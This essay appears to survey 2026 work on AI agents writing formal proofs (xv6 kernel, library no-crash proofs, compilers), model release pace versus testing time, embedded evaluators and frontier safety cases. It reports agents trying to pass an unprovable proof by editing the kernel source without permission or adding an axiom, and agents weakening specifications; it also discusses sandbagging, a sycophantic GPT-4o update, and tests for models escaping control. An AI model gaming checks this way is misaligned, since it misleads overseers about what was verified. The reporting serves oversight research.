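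The defenders have a good point, since an explicit argument gives reviewers something specific to challenge. The Environment Agency could object to Rolls-Royce SMR's unsupported statements because the company had to link each claim to its evidence. But this works only if reviewers have the time and independence to follow those links, so reviewing less thoroughly is a risky way to save time. Making the case clearer is safer. ONR has revised its guidance to encourage clearer and more proportionate cases, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). Such cases should be quicker to review, although they may well take longer to write.

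## Software proofs written by AI agents in 2026

People wrote nearly all the evidence in the records described so far. In 2026, several groups gave much of this work to AI agents, which are language models that can edit files, run programs and work for hours with little supervision. Formal proof suits agents because the proof assistant checks their work. Agents finished some proofs in weeks or months that would once have taken years. They got stuck on others until people helped, and at least once they proved a statement that turned out to mean very little.

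### A Unix kernel in 102 days

xv6 is a small Unix-like operating system for teaching. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level to verify the xv6*, describe how the two of them verified it in 102 days with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. That is fewer than seL4 has, but the kernel does more. It includes a file system and a disk driver, and it runs on several processor cores at once. Kaashoek is one of its authors, and they did not write it with a proof in mind.

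The main theorem is about what a person at the console can see. If the user types `echo hello world`, the machine can print only `hello world` or one of a few listed errors, such as running out of memory. The theorem also covers several other commands, ways of combining them, and files that the user saves before restarting the machine.

Even this narrow result requires a proof that covers nearly the whole kernel, because almost any serious fault there could make the machine print the wrong thing. If the kernel mixed up two programs' memory, for instance, one program could overwrite the other's text. The proof has to start from the first instruction after power-on and cover every order in which eight cores and the disk might act, as well as a power cut at any moment. It also applies directly to the compiled machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

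The theorem does not cover liveness, the property that a system keeps making progress. It specifies which outputs are permitted but does not require any, so a kernel that froze at start-up would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich address this by running xv6 and checking that it prints output. The theorem also does not rule out information leaks, in which one program learns another's data.

### What the people did and what the agents did

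Two cores that each run ten steps can interleave them in 184,756 ways, and a kernel runs far more steps than that. To avoid checking each order separately, the researchers used concurrent separation logic, in which every piece of memory has an owner. Code may change only what it owns, and taking a lock transfers ownership. The researchers could then reason about one core at a time, because no other core can interfere with the memory it owns.

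When a process (a running program) ends, the kernel clears the record of which process started it. In one bug the agents found, the clean-up code held the wrong lock while doing this. In the proof, the code therefore didn't own the record, so the agents could not verify the line that changed it.

The researchers extended this logic to cover the hardware, chose most of the important abstractions, and typed 6,058 prompts. Half the prompts had 13 words or fewer, and many just asked an agent to finish the proof of one function. The agents wrote the proofs, running for 2,153 hours in total with up to eight sessions at once. The subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and the researchers also paid for rented computers.

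Agents did well once somebody had stated clearly what to prove, but they were bad at inventing the concepts that make a proof manageable. When verifying the file system, they reasoned directly about the bytes on the disk, and their specifications became long and fragile. They could finish only after the researchers made them describe the disk in terms of files and directories.

When the goal was unclear, an agent could add lemmas for days without getting closer to a finished proof. The researchers would then stop it, throw away its work and restart with a more precise goal. Three parts of the proof took three attempts each. Donaldson's remark that one never knows how close a proof is to being finished seems to apply to agents too.

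Agents also tried to get around a proof they couldn't complete. The function that finds a free slot for a new file was impossible to prove correct, because a bug elsewhere marked a deleted file's slot as free a moment too early. In one attempt, an agent changed the kernel's source code to make the proof work. In another, an agent added an axiom, a statement that the proof assistant accepts without proof. The researchers caught the first because the agent had no permission to alter the official kernel, and the second because an automatic report listed every axiom behind the main theorem.

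The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in the search program grep. One kernel bug went unnoticed because people had tested xv6 only on an emulator that starts with a hardware feature switched on. The RISC-V standard has that feature off by default, so the kernel would have failed on a machine that followed the standard.

### Comparison with seL4

| | seL4, 2009 | xv6, 2026 |
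|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | about 4 years | 102 days |
| Human effort | about 20 person-years | about half a person-year at most |
| Lines of proof | about 200,000 | about 1.27 million |
| Lines of proof per line of code | about 23 | about 190 |
| Code that the proof covers | C, for one core | machine code, for eight cores |
| Start-up code | assumed correct | proved |
| Information leaks | ruled out by a later proof | not covered |

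Kaashoek and Zeldovich don't report how many hours they spent on xv6, but two people working on nothing else for 102 days would spend a little over half a person-year. With that as an upper limit, xv6 took at most a thirty-fifth of seL4's human effort and about a fourteenth of its calendar time.

AI accounts for only part of this saving. The seL4 team had to develop many of its methods and tools, while the xv6 project started with a mature library for separation logic and an official model of the RISC-V processor. Both researchers had spent years verifying file systems, and Kaashoek knew the kernel thoroughly. A less experienced pair might have needed much longer, because the agents depended on people for the hardest design decisions.

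The proof is far longer than seL4's relative to the size of the kernel. Its 1.27 million lines exclude another 331,000 that tools generated automatically, but include proofs about user programs and general theory that another project could reuse. About 725,000 lines are specific to the kernel, or 109 for each line of code. The proof is long partly because it works at the level of machine instructions. The researchers also had agents spell out arguments that a human would leave to an automatic search, because the explicit versions are quicker to check.

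An agent later translated the whole development into Lean, and the new version was about half as long. Proof length predicted human effort quite well for seL4, but it is probably a poor indicator of how much work people do when agents write the proofs.

The two theorems establish different things. The seL4 team proved that the kernel follows a complete abstract specification, and later proved integrity and confidentiality. The main xv6 theorem is about particular commands at a console, although the project also produced system call specifications that proofs about other programs could use. The xv6 proof covers more of the hardware, because it includes the disk controller writing directly to memory and the processor translating memory addresses, both of which the seL4 team handled through assumptions. The seL4 Foundation still calls the evidence for its kernel unrivalled, which seems right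 for confidentiality, but xv6 is now well ahead on concurrency.

### Repairing the proof after a change

Any change to xv6's source code moves instructions to new addresses in the compiled kernel, which breaks proofs that mention those addresses. The researchers updated the proof to a new version of the kernel 26 times and could measure the work for 25 of those updates. The median measured update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts, and the 25 together used less than 2 per cent of the project's agent time.

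Updating the seL4 proof after a small local optimisation took two to three days. For changes this small, DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis were too pessimistic about verifying modified programs.

The comparison is less favourable for larger changes. Most of the xv6 updates required only mechanical repairs, and none seems to have been as disruptive as reply capabilities, which took the seL4 team about a person-year. The longest update took 12.2 hours. It added a check to the C code, so the agent had to change a specification as well as many addresses. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that changing existing specifications and invariants was the slowest part of the project, because each change affected many other files.

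The researchers did manage one deep change. Their first model of memory assumed that all cores see writes in the same order, which real processors don't guarantee. After they adopted a more realistic model, an agent spent about two days failing to repair the proof of the disk cache. The researchers then had two other agents review its design. The three passed the design back and forth about ten times in a few hours, finding new faults each time, and the first agent then finished the proof in about two hours. Changing an invariant that affects a whole system still takes a lot of work, but it may now take days of agent time instead of months of expert time.

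### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

The next project applied agents to software that people already use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with Theorem, a formal verification company. In a few weeks, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, proved that code from 123 open-source libraries would not crash when called in certain ways.

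The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that looks for bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. For each library, a programmer has written one or more entry points. These are short programs that take a string of bytes and pass it to the library, for example as if it were an image file. If the program crashes, the fuzzer has found a bug.

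An entry point can also serve as a specification. The fuzzer asks whether the program crashes on the inputs it happens to try, and Claude had to prove the same thing for all of them:

*For every input x shorter than 64 MB, running the entry point on x ends in a normal exit.*

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), a normal exit means no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion (an assertion is a check that programmers put in their own code).

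Suppose a library writes past the end of its memory only when four particular bytes of the input have one exact value. A random input has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of triggering the fault. Fuzzers do better than random inputs because they track which code each input reaches and vary the ones that reach new code, but they can still miss the fault for years. A proof has to cover every value of those four bytes, so the person or agent writing it will be unable to prove that the faulty line is safe.

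OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude used this method to find hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and that it also prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) puts the proofs at about 180 million lines of Rocq. According to OpenNET, a program of 18,000 machine instructions has about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 lines per instruction. The kernel-specific part of the xv6 proof has about 83 lines per instruction. The difference is roughly what one would expect, since proving that a program never crashes should be easier than proving what it does.

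The result consists of 239 theorems, one for each entry point, so calling it "123 verified libraries" would overstate it. The theorems don't cover parts of a library that no entry point reaches, and an application might call the library's functions in an order that no entry point uses. The proofs apply to code compiled for a modelled RISC-V machine running a modelled version of Linux, while most laptops and servers have Intel, AMD or Arm processors. Compiling the same source code for one of those produces a different program, so the proof doesn't automatically carry over, although the bug fixes do.

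A proof that software never crashes doesn't show that its output is correct. An image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would pass. OpenNET reports that the team proved more about one piece of software, using Claude to show that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, which compresses data, follows RFC 1950, the public standard for its format. This was possible partly because the standard already existed.

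OSS-Fuzz covers more than a thousand projects, so the 123 may also be among the easier ones. Anthropic sells Claude and has an interest in the result, but this matters less than it would for a safety case, because Rocq checks the proofs. That interest matters more for the choice of what to prove and which attempts to publicise. The project is also not fully independent of xv6, since Zeldovich also co-wrote Anthropic's account.

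### Proving statements that already exist

Other projects gave the AI theorems that people had already stated. One 2026 system combines a language model with a search through possible proof steps and Isabelle's own automatic provers. It proved up to 77.6 per cent of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4, far more than earlier language models or Isabelle's main automatic tool. This is impressive, but the task was easier than verifying seL4 from scratch. The original team had already found the right invariants and divided the argument into lemmas, which was much of the work. The seL4 proofs have also been public since 2014, so the model may have seen some of them in training. The system still left more than a fifth of the theorems unproved, and a complete kernel proof needs all of them.

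In August 2026, agents running an internal Anthropic model took 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic, the proof consists of 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean. By the count of DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, that is more than five times the size of Lean's main mathematical library. The agents used about six billion output tokens (the word fragments that a model writes), roughly 25 times as many as the xv6 project used.

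Poor project management can apparently delay a proof as much as a lack of mathematical ability. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the Fermat project failed at first, when the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together. The project solved this with the same model by adding a shared platform called Prove2Me, which keeps a graph of theorem statements so that each agent can see what others have proved and what to try next. In the xv6 project, agents had been weakening specifications to make the proofs easier, and the researchers got better results after they put each function's specification and proof in separate files.

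### Verified compilers

Agents have also built verified compilers, or parts of them. *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes ten agents that built a small programming language in a weekend, with five proved compiler optimisations and no unproved steps. De Moura, who created Lean, didn't write any of the code. The whole development was about 7,400 lines, a much smaller job than a compiler for a language like C.

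Paraskevopoulou used Claude to prove one pass of CertiRocq, an existing verified compiler, correct in 94.5 hours. Human experts had taken several months to prove a closely related pass. But Claude had their finished proof as a template, so the comparison doesn't show how long Claude would have taken to find a proof from scratch.

The clearest success is the Axon compiler. Rinard (2026) reports that Claude Code wrote all of the compiler's code and proofs in Lean, and that the proofs guarantee that the compiler generates correct code. Rinard argues that nobody needs to inspect the verified parts, though development also included tests and audits.

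In a project closer to commercial use, the investment firm Paradigm is trying to build a verified compiler for Solidity, the most popular language for blockchain programs. Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* describes a finished and verified back end, the half that turns an intermediate language into code the blockchain can run. The back end, whose code no person wrote or read, took more than 1,700 hours of agent time, or about ten weeks, and would have cost about $150,000 at standard prices.

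The agents still needed human help with the proof. These programs can call other programs on the blockchain, and the agents spent days trying to prove that the original and compiled versions behave alike in every possible state of that outside world. A person then suggested a stronger claim, which assumes only that the outside world gives both versions the same answer when they make the same call. This claim was easier to prove because the agents no longer had to describe the outside world.

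The back end is not ready to replace the ordinary compiler. Its output is almost three times as long, and Paradigm warns that nobody has audited it. The proof guarantees that compiled programs behave like their originals, but only tests support the claim that the compiler can handle every valid program. The front end, which would translate Solidity into the intermediate language, doesn't exist yet. So agents have verified some kinds of compilers, but none of these projects has yet matched CompCert as a complete compiler for a major language.

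Theorem's *lf-lean* reports a far larger saving of human effort than the xv6 project. Translating all 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq to Lean took about two days of human effort with AI, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years without it, a factor of 350. But nobody did the translation without AI to test that estimate, and it comes from a company with an incentive to report a large saving.

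### Has the bottleneck moved to specifications?

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. Their example is an engineer at Anthropic who asked Claude to formalise some of the company's own software and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus agree that the bugs were real. But if an AI writes the model and the specification as well as the proof, somebody still has to judge whether the model and specification are right. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, so they would benefit if their argument were right.

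The xv6 project supports them. Near the end, the researchers asked an agent to confirm that the work was complete. It replied that the proof about surviving a power cut was incomplete. The theorem assumed that the machine started each time with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it proved nothing about files a user had saved. Rocq had accepted the proof, and an agent had recorded the problem in its notes, but the notes were so long that neither researcher had read them in full.

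The models of the computer also needed correcting. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 small tests on an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated chip, compared the results with their model, and found 35 discrepancies. For example, their model disk always carried out requests in order, but the emulator's disk sometimes didn't. They also found a bug in the official RISC-V model. Until they fixed such problems, their proofs assumed a better-behaved computer than real ones.

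Reviewers also have a lot to read, even when a machine has checked the proof. To know exactly what the main xv6 theorem means, a reader has to understand 630 definitions that take up 4,627 lines, about 70 per cent of the length of the kernel. The official processor model adds another 21,000 lines. This is still far less to read than the proof, which is over a million lines long, and a second kernel for the same machine could reuse most of the definitions and processor model. But a person would need a good deal of time to check them, and faster agents don't shorten that time.

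Paradigm had similar trouble with its specification, which the team kept changing while the agents were proving it. People had to decide which changes were acceptable, because unsupervised agents tended to move towards something easier. The front end is unfinished partly because Solidity has no formal specification. Paradigm's agents wrote one, and the firm is now running a public contest to find where it differs from Solidity as people use it.

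The specifications for the 123 libraries and for Theorem's textbook translation were easy to write because they cover general properties, such as that a program doesn't crash or that a translation keeps its meaning. A program turned the libraries' existing tests into specifications automatically, and the translation needed only one definition of correctness for all 1,276 statements. Nobody can generate a statement of what a particular program is for in the same way, so these cases don't contradict the argument. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about proofs written by AI but complains that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things, which is one reason why verified systems can still have bugs.

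Finding a proof is also still difficult. Paradigm's agents spent days on one approach before a person suggested a better one, and several parts of the xv6 proof took repeated attempts. According to the xv6 records, at least one agent was active for 1,272 of the 2,448 hours in those 102 days, or 52 per cent. Some records are missing, so the true share is probably a little higher. If the agents had worked instantly, the project might have taken about half as long. The remaining time includes nights, other work, and the days the two researchers needed to work out what they wanted to prove.

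## Frontier model releases and the time left for testing

Kaashoek and Zeldovich needed 102 days to verify a small kernel. A frontier developer typically releases at least one new model in that time. The table lists the most capable general or coding models that three developers released from January 2025 to February 2026, with their announcement dates. It leaves out smaller, cheaper versions.

| Developer | Model | Released | Days since the previous one | Version number |
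|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | | update |
| | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | 87 | new |
| | Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 75 | update |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 55 | update |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 56 | update |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 | update |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | | update |
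| | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 48 | new |
| | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 113 | new |
| | GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 97 | update |
| | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 29 | update |
| | GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 | update |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Pro (experimental) | 5 February 2025 | | new |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 48 | update |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 238 | new |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 93 | update |

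The median time between releases was 73 days for Anthropic, 56 for OpenAI and 93 for Google. Google's figure rests on only three intervals and depends on what counts as a release. On 6 May and 5 June 2025, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with improved previews under the same name. Counting those previews as releases would cut its median to 48 days.

New generations came more slowly. GPT-5 followed GPT-4 after 29 months, Claude 4 followed Claude 3 after more than 14, and Gemini 3 followed Gemini 2.0 after 11. But an assessor can't assume that the releases in between were minor. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model when it came out, despite its version number, and companies seldom publish how much training separates two versions.

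OpenAI kept up its pace through the first half of 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, gives dates for its evaluations in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR reported on GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, 141 days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. If OpenAI skipped no version numbers, it finished a new version about every 47 days. Anthropic had gone from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 by 22 September.

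### How long outside testers get

The time for testing shrank between GPT-4 and the models of 2025. In *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), the Financial Times quoted a tester who had six months to evaluate GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, and who said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. By April 2025, according to the same article, some testers of o3 were getting less than a week. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its checks more efficient.

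METR had more time, about three weeks with early versions of o3 and about four with GPT-5. Four weeks is half of OpenAI's median release interval, so a team that spent that long on every OpenAI model would spend half the year on that company alone.

Developers can gain time for testing by sharing a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through its development. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that outside assessors of o3 received both early checkpoints and the final release candidates. But further training can change the model, so somebody has to show that the early results still hold. The makers of Sizewell B's protection software would have had to do the same after changing their program.

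By 2026, testers were getting more information, but there is little evidence that they had more time before release. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to the final checkpoint, another version that OpenAI called "railfree", and the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes before answering. OpenAI also answered questions about some of its key safety claims, but its legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published.

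Some of the longer work is now scheduled independently of model releases. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses several companies, including their most capable internal models, and METR plans to repeat the assessment periodically. This eases the pressure of a launch date, but a company can release a model between assessments.

Most reviews of the companies' own risk reports have come out well after the models were released. On 12 March, 35 days after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's report on the model's sabotage risk. By then Anthropic had revised the report, so METR had to prepare a second review. On 8 May, METR (2026) published a review of part of another February report from Anthropic.

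The gap was longer for Anthropic's August report, which covered the models it had on 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November, 113 days after that date. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but its review would have been more useful to Anthropic in July, because METR thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

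### Why the release date misleads

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before the public could use it. A company's staff can use a model between training and release, and agents built on it may have access to source code, computers and the training of later models. Outside testing just before release comes too late to prevent harm from this internal use.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this argument using a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident arose long before the model was finished, so tests of the finished model could not have caught it. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that the risk depends partly on the developer's monitoring and on how its staff respond to warnings. A tester who can only send prompts to the model learns little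 about either. Apollo sells its evaluation expertise and would benefit from wider access, but the point about timing doesn't depend on that.

Models also keep changing after release. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which had been public for almost a year, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with users had looked good, but some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. The update needed its own safety check, even though it would not appear in a count of model launches.

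Faster progress also makes a fixed testing window less adequate. Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the increase. If the estimate is about right, 30 days of testing now has to cover roughly as much change between models as 60 days did before.

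### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside assessors work on their premises. These assessors can study a model during training and internal use, so they don't have to fit all their work into the last weeks before release.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". The six team members have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Under the older terms, Anthropic had the right to block the *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, though it removed nothing, as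 Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) note in that review.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. METR's staff can examine checkpoints from that run and choose their own priorities within the agreed limits. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

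Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will look for signs that models try to escape human control. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of the conditions.

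| Assessor and company | Time | Main limit on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, first assessment | 11 weeks, August to October 2026 | Anthropic can remove non-public information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | 6 weeks from early December 2026 | no results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 4 months | nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

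METR's 11 weeks and Apollo's four months are longer than the testing windows of 2025, but not long compared with the release intervals. METR's period is slightly longer than Anthropic's median interval, and Apollo's is about twice OpenAI's. Unless OpenAI slows down, it will probably release two more models before Apollo finishes. Apollo's work may still apply to those models, because Apollo is studying how OpenAI trains and monitors its models in general.

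The assessments are also small. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny, so the assessment took about half a person-year. The FAA spent about 33 person-years reviewing the changes to the 737 MAX. METR was answering a narrower question, but without an established method.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Because of these limits on publication, outsiders already have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most.

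The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could be more serious. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and internal use is a major reason for embedding assessors. The OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee will receive the complete findings, so a warning would at least reach people with authority over the company. Transluce can also ask for more access during the assessment, and will publish what access OpenAI refused.

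OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that OpenAI has not met Altman's commitment.

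*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter. That would fit the release schedules much better than a single pilot. It would not solve the problem Cotra (2026) raises in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, which is that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good test score may only mean that training taught the model to do well on the test. Cotra therefore wants assessors to publish their evidence so that other researchers can develop better methods, and redactions slow that work.

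### What the law requires before release

The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine their developers took effect a year later. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has used, or will use, more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training. The Act then requires the developer to evaluate the model and take measures against serious risks.

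Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed the voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards by the time they put it on the market. In some cases they can send an interim version then and the full report up to 15 working days later. The code also suggests that 20 working days is enough for most evaluations, which is close to the four weeks METR had with GPT-5.

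California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model before or at release. The report must summarise the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and describe how far outside evaluators were involved. The law also applies before release, since large developers must send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

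New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Lawmakers then amended it to follow California's law more closely. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

All three sets of rules require documents, but none sets a minimum wait between the document and the release, so a company can publish its model and its report at the same time. None requires an authority to approve the model first, as the FAA must with an airliner. The European Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal only after it is on the market. The rules therefore add to the developer's work before release without adding any review time.

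### A wait before building the next model

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to go further. He argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that capabilities should advance slowly enough for work on preventing risks to keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that includes risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and "speed limits" on AI that improves itself.

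The speed limit would be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days between finishing a much stronger model and using it to help build the next one. The wait is meant to stop each model from immediately speeding up work on its successor. It would not directly delay the model's release, because a company could sell the model on the first day as long as its own researchers didn't use it to improve future models.

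Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, about a fifth of its median release interval. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Amodei said that the company might lengthen the wait over time, and that even a short one prevents a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how much a waiting period would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed ASI by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Amodei had written of gaining an extra year or two.

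The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous model while they wait. Suppose each new model makes research 10 per cent faster than the one before. In a 60-day wait, a team does work that would have taken about 55 days with the new model, so it loses only five or six days. The loss is greater if each model brings a larger improvement, and losses add up over several generations. The 126-day figure depends on how the forecasting model represents these effects, so it is a rough guide at best, but the basic argument is sound.

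*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, by the mathematician Häggström (2026), calls the 14 days wholly inadequate. Häggström supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and a dangerous level of capability, in which case six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks. He would rather stop development, which Amodei considers neither feasible nor desirable.

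Others object to the regulation itself. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic, and Congress has not adopted them.

The 60-day wait might help testing more than it changes the pace of AI. It is at least twice as long as METR had with o3 or GPT-5, though well short of the 144 days that the FDA and device makers together take on average to complete a 510(k). Embedded assessors could use the time to study the finished model before it begins to influence its successor. But a waiting period doesn't guarantee this, and if the company released the model on the first day, the public would be using it throughout the assessment.

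Anthropic has tried a longer delay at another stage. It put off the first phase of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, and will wait longer if its safety and security work isn't ready. The Straits Times reports that the company moved staff to security and monitoring and, by its own count, found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though many may have been minor. The staff were available because the company had postponed other work, which it would not need to do during a delay that let researchers carry on with the previous model.

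## Safety cases and risk reports for frontier models

Inspectors reviewing a British reactor work from the operator's safety case. Assessors of frontier models have no settled equivalent, although researchers have sketched what one might contain and Anthropic has published several risk reports that come close. METR reviewed all or part of four of these reports and recorded when it started and finished three of the reviews.

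### What a case would contain

The 2024 safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues is for a model that anyone with a free account can use. Each year, the chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in 10 million. Nobody could show this by watching the model in use, because by the formula for reactor protection software, 99 per cent confidence would take about 46 million years without such an event.

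The developer therefore makes an indirect case, called an inability argument, that the model isn't capable enough to cause the harm even if someone tries to use it that way. Experts identify the abilities that would make the harm possible and set a limit, or red line, for each. The developer must then show that the model stays below every red line. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and don't claim that such a case would be sound.

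Many developers already have a safety framework, a company-wide plan for what to do when any model reaches a dangerous level of ability. A safety case covers one model, and its author must also justify the framework by explaining why a model below the company's limits is safe enough.

Suppose a company wants to argue that its new model can't help someone with basic biology training grow a dangerous virus. It writes a test about laboratory problems, then runs a trial in which volunteers attempt a harmless version of the work with help from various AI models. It finds that models scoring below 50 per cent on the test don't help the volunteers. The new model scores 35 per cent. The company expects better prompts and software to raise that score by up to ten points over the next year, to 45 per cent at most, which is still below the threshold. The figures in this example and in the table are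 invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Time | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model scoring below 50 per cent gives no useful help | trial with volunteers | 6 months | still holds |
| The new model scores 35 per cent | the test | 1 day | expires |
| Nobody can get a higher score out of it today | attempts with better prompts and extra training | 4 weeks | expires |
| Improvements will add at most ten points in a year | trends from earlier models | 1 week | needs checking again |

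The trial takes longest, but the company can reuse it because it established what a score means for any model. The test takes a day and must be repeated for each new model. Updating the safety case is therefore quick as long as models score well below the threshold. But if the next model scores 45 per cent, the expected improvement would take it to 55, and the argument would fail. The company would then need a different argument, for example that its safeguards stop people from getting the help, and most of the old evidence would not support it.

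The third claim is the hardest to settle, because someone may always find a better prompt, and a model might score badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) raise both problems in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* They also don't know how to word the top claim, how to measure confidence in an argument, or how far test results apply to new situations. They write that "we can't yet write full and correct safety cases", a statement that probably dates from early 2025 and is still on the institute's website. Anthropic's reports since then give little reason to withdraw it.

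### Four reports from Anthropic

Anthropic's first two risk reports cover sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. The later two also cover other risks, such as AI that automates research.

| Report | Models covered | Date of report | METR's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report | Opus 4 (released 22 May 2025) and Opus 4.1 (5 August 2025) | main draft 20 August 2025 | 69 days, to 28 October 2025 |
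| Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) | 10 February 2026 | 21 days, to 4 March 2026 |
| February risk report | Opus 4.6 and less capable models | February 2026 | 52 days, to 27 April 2026, on one section |
| August risk report | public models as of 15 July 2026, and two internal ones | 14 August 2026 | section on automated R&D, published 5 November 2026 (the review described earlier) |

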